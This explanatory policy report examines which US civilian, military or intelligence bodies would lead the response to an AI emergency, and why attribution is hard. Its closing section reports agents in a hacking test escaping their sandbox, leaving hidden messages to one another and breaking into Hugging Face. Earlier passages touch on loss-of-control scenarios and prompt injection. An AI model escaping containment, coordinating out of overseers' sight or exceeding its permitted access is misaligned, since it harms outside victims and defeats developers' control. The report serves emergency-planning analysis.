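# Civil versus military leadership when an AI emergency implicates national security

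## Civil, military and intelligence leadership in an emergency

When a hurricane, a bombing or a computer intrusion overwhelms the people who would normally handle it, some public body has to lead the response. In most democracies, civilian agencies lead after a disaster, police after a crime, and the armed forces in a war. Intelligence services mostly supply information to the others.

An AI emergency, in which an AI system causes, carries out or enables harm too large or too fast for ordinary procedures, complicates that arrangement. A fault in a commercial product can look just like an attack by a foreign state, and officials may have to choose between a civilian and a military lead before they know which they face. The United States has not done much of the planning for such a situation. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency planning, notes that California, New York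 and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, but finds no US federal plan for responding when a system becomes dangerously capable.

### What each body is for

Emergency managers are civilian officials who plan for disasters and coordinate the response. In the United States, they work for cities, counties and states, and at the national level for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They answer to elected executives and have little power to compel anyone. A governor or president can declare an emergency, which releases money and loosens some rules, but managers' everyday tools are stockpiles, shelters, evacuation plans and up-to-date contact lists. For computer networks, the nearest American equivalent is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect government and essential services from cyberattack.

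Police protect people and property, enforce the law, keep public order, and detect and prevent crime, according to DCAF's *La réforme de la police*. (DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, is a foundation that advises states on reforming their police, armies and intelligence services.) Police can search, seize and arrest, and with a judge's approval they can make a company hand over its records. They answer to a local or national government and also, case by case, to the courts, which may throw out improperly gathered evidence.

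The armed forces exist mainly for national defence. DCAF's *The Armed Forces* (2022) says they need closer control than other public bodies because the law lets them use lethal force offensively and can require their members to give up their lives. In an emergency they can provide people, transport and engineers, and they are used to acting on orders at any hour. Some also have specialists in computer operations, who in the United States belong to Cyber Command. The head of government gives them orders through a defence ministry, while parliament controls the budget and in many countries must approve deployments. Domestic work is a secondary task, but Schnabel and Krupanski's *Mapping Evolving Internal Roles of the Armed Forces* found that the militaries of established Western democracies now do a widening range of it, often under the direction of civilian agencies.

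Intelligence services collect and analyse information about threats so that political leaders can act on it. They may intercept communications and run secret operations abroad, but DCAF's *Intelligence Services* notes that they usually cannot arrest or detain anyone; in some states, they must by law hand a case to officers outside the intelligence services when an arrest is needed. They answer to ministers or a president, and to oversight committees and courts that do much of their work in private.

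DCAF also distinguishes security intelligence from police intelligence, a distinction that matters a good deal in an AI emergency. Security services try to predict and prevent an event, and they hide their sources. Their findings need only be a sound basis for action. Police gather evidence after someone has broken the law, and that evidence has to withstand scrutiny in open court. A president might be able to act on an intercepted message that a prosecutor could not use, because the agency that intercepted it will not tell a defence lawyer how it did so.

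In the United States, military and intelligence bodies overlap. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and works on cybersecurity, is part of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). The officer who runs the NSA also leads Cyber Command.

### Leading, supporting and commanding

People arguing about "putting the military in charge" often confuse leading, supporting and commanding, which are legally distinct. Leading a response means setting its priorities and coordinating the bodies taking part. Supporting it means supplying people, equipment or information toward priorities set by someone else. Commanding means giving orders that the recipient is legally required to obey. After an earthquake, for example, a civilian manager may decide that a town needs a bridge by Thursday, but the army engineers who build it take their orders from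 their own officers.

A lead agency therefore need not command anyone outside its own staff. FEMA's *Unified Command* describes an arrangement with no single commander, which suits incidents that no one agency has the authority or resources to manage alone. The agencies approve common objectives together, and each keeps its authority over its own people.

Countries differ in how far troops deployed at home come under civilian direction. According to DCAF's guide for journalists on reporting on the armed forces, command in most cases passes to the domestic authority that normally handles emergencies or law enforcement, and legislation should specify who commands, when troops may deploy and who must authorise it. In the United States, however, federal troops providing Defense Support of Civil Authorities stay under military command even though the civilian agency is in charge of the response.

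The National Guard, the mostly part-time force that each US state maintains, complicates this because its members can serve in three legal statuses. The president commands them under Title 10 of the US Code, while the governor commands them under Title 32 and on state active duty. The federal government pays them under both titles, and the state pays them on state active duty. A Guard member doing the same cyber work can therefore move from a governor's command to the president's from one day to the next, and different legal limits then apply.

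### What counts as an AI emergency

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has the most developed vocabulary for AI accidents. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by the harm they cause or could cause. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms someone's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates legal rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or comparably severe harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

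The last of these comes closest to an AI emergency, but the OECD terms measure only harm, and whether an event is an emergency can also depend on how fast it unfolds. The terms also cover malfunction, deliberate misuse and accidental misuse without distinguishing between them. This suits an accident register, which is meant to count everything, but gives little help to an official deciding whether to call a regulator, the police or the military.

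*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the response to time-sensitive national security threats through three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control after its developer uses it to speed up AI research, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Counterintelligence would handle the theft first, and the weapon would involve police and public health officials. No department is obviously responsible for the escaped system. The paper calls on the federal government to clarify each department's role, since such risks could cross the usual boundaries between departments.

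It is also hard to decide when an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response when human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. China does, however, class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

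One event can be a product failure, a crime, a disaster and a foreign attack at once. Existing law gives each of these its own lead agency and its own rules about evidence and secrecy, generally on the assumption that someone can tell early on which category applies. In an AI emergency, private companies also hold much of the evidence and much of the expertise needed to interpret it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis of this kind, and that hiring more of them typically takes months when the response would be a matter of days.

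### The power-company case

The power-company case is a hypothetical incident that illustrates the problem. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, is running from a rented cloud account. It enters the control systems of a regional electricity company, and 400,000 homes lose power. The agent's traffic passes through servers in a rival state, and its underlying model belongs to a US developer. Nobody knows whether a state directed the agent, a criminal did, or this was autonomous misbehaviour, meaning harmful action that no person instructed the system to take.

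Every body described above has a reason to be involved in this incident. Emergency managers must deal with a blackout that has left hospitals on generators and stopped medical equipment in people's homes. Police have reason to investigate because breaking into the control systems is a crime if a person directed it. Intelligence agencies will be interested in the servers abroad, though intruders commonly route traffic through other people's machines, so the location is weak evidence of who is responsible. If a foreign state was behind the incident, the president may want military options. If the developer's product malfunctioned, the matter may end in regulatory action and a long lawsuit.

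Under the OECD definitions, the blackout is an AI incident from the first minute because it disrupts critical infrastructure. Whether it is a serious incident is harder to say. To qualify through disruption alone, the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and power companies usually restore service. If the blackout caused a death, it would qualify as a serious incident.

The evidence is scattered across several companies, and no government agency holds any of it at the start. The electricity company has the records of its own control systems. The cloud provider knows who rented the account, or at least what name and payment card they used. The developer may have records of how the customer used the model, and its engineers are most likely to recognise odd behaviour in the model.

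The closest thing to a rehearsal is a set of four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a cyberattack of unknown origin (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The attack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

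Until that news arrived, the groups could not agree on a response without settling on a culprit. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait, whereas if a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. A government could hardly do both, but Smith and colleagues also recorded a few steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

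These were two-hour discussions of a fictional crisis. According to the published tally, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The discussions are evidence of what informed people ask for under pressure, but not of which response would have worked.

### The case for civilian leadership

There are serious arguments for both models, and governments do not always choose one over the other. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force announced in October 2026, is led by both the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator.

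The argument for civilian leadership starts from what has to happen first. In the power-company case, someone must restore electricity, look after the people without it, shut off the cloud account and stop the agent spreading to the next utility. These tasks are necessary whoever was behind the incident, and nearly all of them take place on private property with the help of private companies. The RAND players similarly concluded that the government could shut down possibly compromised machines only in partnership with the firms that build and run them. A civilian agency that already works with those firms has a head start.

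Civilian leadership may also get more cooperation from companies. Their lawyers will worry about giving customer records to any part of government, and will worry more about giving them to a spy agency that might keep them for other purposes. The public also has to trust official advice about when the power will return and whether the water is safe, and a general giving that advice would suggest that the government had already decided the country was under attack.

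Civilian agencies are also easier to hold accountable, because they can usually explain their decisions in public during the response, and legislators and courts can examine those decisions afterwards without first arguing over classified files. DCAF lists the risks of using soldiers for domestic work, including militarised policing, misapplied force, undue political influence and reduced readiness for war. In the worst cases, armed forces have used internal security missions as a pretext for interfering in politics, including through coups. DCAF's *Intelligence Oversight* (2017) cautions that intelligence services can threaten democratic government even when they act in the public interest.

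The weak point is capacity. An agency can have contacts at every company and still lack staff who can analyze an unfamiliar AI agent in the middle of the night.

### The case for military or intelligence leadership

Advocates of a military or intelligence lead would start with that weakness. Cyber Command and the NSA already have trained staff with security clearances who study intrusions into foreign and domestic networks, so they would not have to recruit them mid-crisis. Their chain of command also saves time, since an officer can send a team without negotiating with other agencies. If the agent is moving from one utility to the next, an hour's delay could leave another city without power.

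Secrecy can help as well. If a person is directing the agent, they can use each public statement about what investigators have found to decide what to change. If the best clue came from an intercepted call or an ally's spy, the officials running the response must be allowed to see it, and many civilian responders and nearly all company engineers are not.

The strongest part of the argument is that military and intelligence agencies can act abroad. An American search warrant has no force over a server in a rival state, and that state's police are unlikely to help. An intelligence service may be able to find out what the server was doing, and a military cyber force may be able to disrupt it, if the law and the president allow. The RAND players asked for ways to strike back at the runaway agents and to deter other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy.

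The claim to superior skill holds for break-ins to computer networks, where military and intelligence staff have long experience, but it is weaker for the AI agent itself. Many of the RAND players observed that AI talent is mainly in the private sector, and some thought the government would need a fast-track partnership with the AI companies just to analyse such a system. A general leading the response to the blackout would soon need the developer's help, much as a civilian would.

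## Who leads a cyber or AI incident in the United States

The United States has written rules on who leads the response to a major cyber incident but no equivalent for an AI emergency, so officials in the power-company case would start from the cyber rules. President Obama set them out in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41, an instruction to federal agencies rather than a law passed by Congress. The directive, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016), splits the response into jobs that run at the same time and names a civilian lead for each, with no single agency in charge of the whole response.

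### How Directive 41 divides the work

The directive covers any event on a computer network that harms, or is about to harm, computers, the data on them or the physical equipment they control. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Neither definition mentions an attacker, so an AI agent that broke into a utility with nobody directing it would qualify, even though much of the directive was written with a human opponent in mind.

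Threat response is investigative work, which includes collecting evidence at the victim's premises, working out who was responsible, finding other victims and looking for ways to disrupt the intruder. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI and a task force of agencies that investigate intrusions.

Asset response means helping victims protect their systems and fix the weaknesses the intruder used, and warning anyone else who may have the same weaknesses. The Department of Homeland Security leads this work, at first through a centre whose role CISA has since taken over.

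Intelligence support means assessing the threat, sharing that assessment with the other responders and identifying what is still unknown. The lead agency is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

A private company hit by an incident handles its own customers, lawyers and press, usually without federal involvement. One federal department for each industry coordinates the government's efforts to understand how the incident affects the business. For power companies, it is the Department of Energy, according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

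In a significant incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings together the lead agencies, the department responsible for the affected industry and, where useful, states, companies and foreign partners. The senior committees of the National Security Council can order one formed, and so can the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee of the relevant agencies chaired by a White House official. A request from two of those agencies is also enough. The government must form one when the victim is on Homeland Security's list of infrastructure owners for whom a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

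Like FEMA's unified command, the group has no commander, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. Suppose the FBI wants to watch an intruder for another hour to learn where it came from, but CISA wants it off the network now. The White House directive requires responders to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal, but it does not settle which agency should get its way. The dispute would go to the Cyber Response Group, then to the National Security Council's committees, and finally to the president.

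### The severity scale

The Obama administration published a six-level severity scale alongside the directive. The descriptions below follow the plain-language version in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews, late November 2026).

| Level | Colour | Meaning | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Ordinary handling |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Ordinary handling |
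| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences | Ordinary handling |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable impact expected on national security, public safety or the economy | Coordination under Directive 41 |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | The same |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | The same |

The procedure changes at level 3, where the coordination effort begins, according to techyes' *White house cybersecurity incident coordination scale*. Below that level, agencies still investigate, help the victim and share intelligence, but through their everyday channels. The directive adds no powers at levels 4 and 5, and it does not give the armed forces the lead at any level.

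Choosing a level is partly guesswork. *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events*, a 2019 policy brief from CISSM at the University of Maryland, objected that the directive gave no standard method for ranking incidents and did not draw important distinctions between types. CISA now calculates a score for incidents on federal networks. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, CISA's analysts judge the potential impact, the effects on other industries and the character of whoever was responsible. In the power-company case, they would have to leave the last item blank. The blackout would still reach level 3 on its effects alone, and it might reach level 5 if the agent were moving on to other utilities.

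### Whether the rules still apply

Directive 41 appears to be in force, but it is hard to be certain because a president can replace such a directive with a signature and keep the replacement classified. Neither of the two AI documents that President Trump signed in June 2026 mentions Directive 41, though one of them cancels another earlier instruction, National Security Memorandum 25.

The more detailed National Cyber Incident Response Plan is out of date. The government published it in 2016, as the 2016 annex required. CISA (2024) released a draft update on 16 December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. The draft contained the first proposed changes to the plan since its publication, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Nearly two years later, Matthews still described the update as a draft and the 2016 plan as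 the existing framework.

The delay has limited effect on who leads, because the draft keeps the FBI responsible for responding to the threat, CISA for technical help and intelligence officials for analysis. However, the country is preparing for AI-driven incidents with a plan that predates AI agents.

### What can move the lead to defence or intelligence

The written rules give defence or intelligence officials the lead when an incident affects their own networks. Under the White House annex, the defence secretary manages the investigation and repair on the military's information network, and the director of national intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies. The rule applies only to those networks. If an AI agent got into a power company and a nearby air base, the defence secretary would manage the response on the base's network, while the FBI and CISA kept their roles at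 the company. An attack on a weapons manufacturer would not give the Defense Department the lead either, but the department would have a seat in the coordination group because it is responsible for that industry.

Under the written rules, blaming a foreign state does not change which agency leads. The White House directive even gives the possible involvement of a foreign state as a reason for choosing the Justice Department and the FBI. Once officials are confident that a state was responsible, the president will probably give more weight to military and intelligence advice, but no rule requires this.

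The president can reassign the lead at will because Directive 41 is only a presidential instruction. But a new directive cannot give an agency powers that a statute withholds, and Directive 41 and both June documents leave agencies' legal authorities unchanged. The president could tell a general to set the priorities for the blackout, but that would not give the general's staff the FBI's power to investigate crimes.

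The least settled case is harm that amounts to an armed attack. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence after such an attack, and a cyber operation that killed as many people as a bombing might qualify. The armed forces would then command any military operation abroad, on the president's orders. Directive 41 does not cover this case, and a level 5 rating does not mean that an armed attack has taken place, since an AI system that nobody directed could also threaten lives on that scale. Unless the president ordered otherwise, CISA would go on helping the utility at home while the military acted overseas.

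### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The June documents gave defence and intelligence agencies more of the government's AI work, mostly work done before an incident. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director decides which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose hacking ability crosses a classified threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the tests together, and the NSA director must consult the head of CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser before deciding.

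The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

It also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, verifies them and decides which patches to send out first. The Treasury had done little on AI before 2026. That changed with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks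 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and he reportedly pressed for faster action on infrastructure as a whole.

CISA's tasks under the order are closer to its usual work. It issues binding instructions for defending civilian federal networks, and it helps local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

None of this establishes who leads during an incident. The closest provision directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That would help if a criminal had directed the agent in the power-company case, but it is of little use against an agent acting on its own.

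The order could still affect who has useful knowledge during an incident. If the agent ran on a covered model, the NSA would already have a classified assessment of that model's hacking ability. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention engineers at a utility that the model might attack.

### Memorandum NSPM-11

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence, intelligence and other national security work. It directs agencies to adopt leading commercial models faster and to buy from several suppliers. The NSA's AI Security Center is to help willing companies protect their models, for instance by sharing threat intelligence and running joint tests. The director of national intelligence is to prioritize collecting information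 on foreign AI. The memorandum also orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts, which might ease the shortage of specialists that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned about.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term after that, so its public text assigns the job to nobody. The definition also doesn't fit an AI emergency well. It covers recovery when an AI system suffers degraded performance, data loss or data leaks, whether from a malfunction or an attack, but in the power-company case the agent may have worked properly while harming others. A classified annex was due by early September 2026 and could assign the job.

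Another clause of the memorandum could complicate an emergency shutdown. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that military personnel depend on. If a developer found a dangerous fault in a model and wanted to withdraw every copy at once, it might first need the Defense Department's approval to withdraw the copies in military use.

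### The reasons and the objections

The administration justifies the order by arguing that advanced AI raises security problems no single agency can handle, and that heavy regulation would slow the American companies whose technology the country needs for its defence. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The administration's stated reasons for NSPM-11 are military. In the memorandum, it blames earlier administrations for slow adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that the memorandum preserves clear lines of accountability.

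EPIC, a privacy group, disputes that last point. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law.

The objection most directly relevant to leadership came from OpenAI and others, who argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models rather than the NSA, Horizon reports. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to evaluate models for national security risks. Under the June order, the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role.

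The NSA has some of the government's best hackers, and a test of hacking ability needs them. But a civilian evaluator could publish more of its methods and brief a utility or a state governor more easily. It could also study risks unrelated to hacking, such as help with biological weapons, without making an intelligence agency the government's general expert on commercial AI. Companies may be more candid with an agency that does not also spy, although the Commerce Department's agreements are also voluntary and a developer could withdraw from them. The case for a civilian evaluator looks stronger for general evaluation than for testing how well a model can break into networks.

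### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, shortly after AI chief executives signed an AI pledge he called "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is a vice chair. Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission and Kupor the federal government's personnel office. According to Ruberry, the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members.

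The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes in mid-February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

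The part most relevant to an emergency is a reporting system Michael is to build for AI companies, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that the force has no statutory authority, so it has to rely on pressure and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself on safety and security, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

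By November the force was looking beyond the AI companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the force had discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, a month before the law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire. The force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. This is softer than October's warning and probably more useful, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to consult its lawyers before contacting the government.

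These are policy and early-warning tasks, and Directive 41 still governs who leads a live response. But an intelligence official chairs the force, and a defence official is building the channel through which AI companies would report trouble. In a crisis, people tend to call whoever they already talk to. The president could also turn to the force for advice because he already associates its members with AI.

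### CISA's position

CISA is responsible for a large part of any cyber response, but it has been shrinking. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. In its new strategic plan, published in October, CISA promises closer partnerships with infrastructure operators but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

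CISA has also been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. CISA may still be involved in ways that haven't been made public, and the June order gave it a formal role in testing models.

*CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan that CISA gave its staff in November for reacting quickly to such threats. The plan sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond, and it uses terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. The shared vocabulary should help if CISA has to brief generals in an emergency, but it will not make up for the agency's staff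 shortage.

Nick Leiserson of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology told two House subcommittees in his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, that congressional leadership was needed to "shore up our institutions" against AI-enabled attacks (Leiserson, 2026).

### The first day of the power-company case

On the first day, the electricity company would lead its own repairs, and state and local emergency managers would look after the people without power. The company would probably call the FBI or CISA, and whichever agency heard first would have to alert the other federal agencies.

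The FBI would then lead the investigation, even with servers abroad. Its agents would collect the company's records and try to find out who rented the cloud account. CISA would lead the technical help, removing the agent from the control systems and warning other utilities. The director of national intelligence would lead the intelligence work and would presumably ask the NSA about the servers abroad. The Energy Department would track the effect on the power supply. Neither the defence secretary nor Cyber Command would have a lead role unless the agent had also reached a military network or the president had stepped in.

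A coordination group would almost certainly form, by order if the company is on Homeland Security's list and otherwise at the request of any two agencies. Because the incident has physical effects, the White House annex calls for this group to combine with whoever is managing the federal response to the blackout, most likely FEMA.

The documents do not name an agency to deal with the AI developer. Someone would have to ask the developer to suspend the customer's access, preserve its records and explain the model's behaviour. The FBI could ask to get evidence, and CISA to stop the agent. The developer might meanwhile be reporting to Michael's new system at the Defense Department. Three federal offices could therefore make different requests of the same few engineers.

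There is also no rule for what happens if the FBI concludes that no person was behind the incident. The bureau leads the threat response because there may be a culprit to find. If there isn't one, the urgent task is to learn why the model acted as it did and whether other copies are about to do the same. The NSA and the Commerce Department's evaluators could each claim that task, but neither Directive 41 nor the public 2026 documents assign it to anyone.

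## Telling an attack from an accident or an AI acting on its own

Attribution means deciding who or what caused an incident and how confident one can be in that conclusion. In the power-company case, the president would use it to determine whether the country faces a hostile government or a defective product.

### Four explanations

In a state attack, a government or someone working for it used the agent to attack the power company, perhaps as sabotage or to test a weapon for a later war. In criminal misuse, a person without government backing directed the agent, most likely for a ransom.

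An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended, either through a malfunction or through autonomous misbehaviour. In a malfunction, a maintenance contractor's agent with permission to be on the network might send a substation the wrong command because of a software bug. In autonomous misbehaviour, the agent is working well, but it might break into the utility because the computers there hold something useful for the task its user set.

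These explanations can be hard to separate. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls an action "uninstructed" if neither the system's operator nor any adversary directed it. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the result as instructed, even though the agent's user did nothing wrong. One incident can also have two causes. A criminal might tell an agent to steal customer records, and the agent might cut the power along the way, though no one suggested it.

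If nobody directed an AI agent to cause harm, it also matters whether the agent malfunctioned or misbehaved. A bug in one contractor's set-up will probably affect only that set-up, but a model that breaks into a utility to finish a task may do the same when other customers give it similar work.

### The evidence and who holds it

Five kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. The times below are rough estimates for an incident in the United States.

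| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traces | The route into the utility and what the agent did there | The utility, the cloud provider, internet companies | Hours at home, far longer abroad |
| Account and payment records | Who rented the account, or whose identity they stole | The cloud provider, banks | Hours if the holder volunteers them, days with a court order |
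| Instructions to the model | Whether anyone asked for an attack | The user, the cloud provider, sometimes the developer | Hours to days, if anyone kept them |
| The developer's logs | The steps that led the model to act, and whether other copies behave the same way | The AI developer | Hours to weeks |
| Intelligence on a state's plans | Whether a government ordered the attack | Intelligence agencies and allies | Minutes if they already have it, otherwise perhaps never |

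US law allows, but does not require, a cloud provider to hand over customer records without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A blackout that puts hospitals on generators would probably qualify. A 2022 statute will eventually make infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but key details were still uncertain in September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

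Some of this evidence may not exist, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions built around this problem. In the exercises, criminals first exploited FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing. Then an equally capable open-weight competitor appeared, and officials lost the leverage they had over the first developer.

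### How investigators attribute an ordinary intrusion

Investigators usually start with the victim's machines. They recover the intruder's software, its commands and the network addresses it contacted, then compare them with earlier cases. Analysts cluster intrusions that share tools, servers and habits, and treat each cluster as the work of one group until something contradicts that. The group's working hours or the language settings on its computers can suggest where it is. Analysts also ask who would want what the intruder took. Intelligence agencies may then add an intercepted message or information from a human source. Analysts give the final judgement with a stated level of confidence.

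In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as work on several levels at once, from the technical question of how the intruder got in to the political question of who was responsible and why. No single clue is conclusive, and a careful intruder can plant false ones.

Skill and persistence have been among the more useful clues that a state is behind an attack. Finding an unknown flaw used to take rare expertise, and keeping up an intrusion for months meant paying a team. When investigators saw both, and no obvious way to profit, they could reasonably guess that a state was the sponsor. That reasoning depends on skilled labour being scarce, which is no longer a safe assumption.

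### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 20 July 2026, Fadilpašić's *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026) reported that an AI agent had powered a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the time Hugging Face published its own account a week later, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the agents were known to belong to OpenAI. Nobody had told them to attack the company.

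OpenAI's technical report says the models were taking an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off so the test would measure their full ability. They escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to solve the test.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the incident from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 8 May, an agent with an accidentally impossible task found that it could write files to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Other agents found the files and began leaving messages there. On 26 May, agents gained indirect access to the internet, and a month later they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Their activity overloaded the system on 4 July. OpenAI revoked the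 compromised credentials, deleted the messages and patched the flaw, but agents then used another previously unknown flaw to escape and reach Hugging Face.

OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, it asked for the credentials its agents had used to be revoked, and learned that they had already been disabled because the attacker had used them.

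The full extent emerged later. In late August, an independent report found that 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face (TechCentral.ie, *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September, researchers traced the hijacking of user accounts and probing of Hugging Face back to May (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026).

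### Which assumptions fail

The intrusion came from software that a company was testing, but an investigator who saw only Hugging Face's side could easily have suspected a state. The intrusion involved hundreds of apparent operators and two months of activity, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "really impressive cyberoffense work" (Schneier (2026), in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*).

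Persistence is also a poor guide, because developers train models to be persistent. An agent that keeps trying for weeks might have a government behind it, or it might just be trying to finish a task. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model in June, and OpenAI acknowledges in its report that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse.

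Motive is also harder to infer. Analysts normally work backwards from the target to whoever would benefit from the attack, but Hugging Face made sense as a target only to someone who knew what test the models were taking. Other clues can implicate innocent people. OpenAI found that its agents had used credentials that third parties had left exposed in public, so an investigator tracing those credentials would have been led to the third parties instead of OpenAI. Analysts can learn little from an attacker's working hours when the attacker is software that runs all night, and a model's style of writing commands may identify the model but not which of its many customers was using it.

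Criminals with AI tools make the source of an incident even harder to identify. On 30 November, CISA warned about ready-made attack frameworks built around AI agents. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that intruders with these tools use the same techniques and target the same flaws as before, but can work faster and hit more organisations. The speed and breadth of a campaign are therefore a weaker guide than they were to the size of the organisation behind it.

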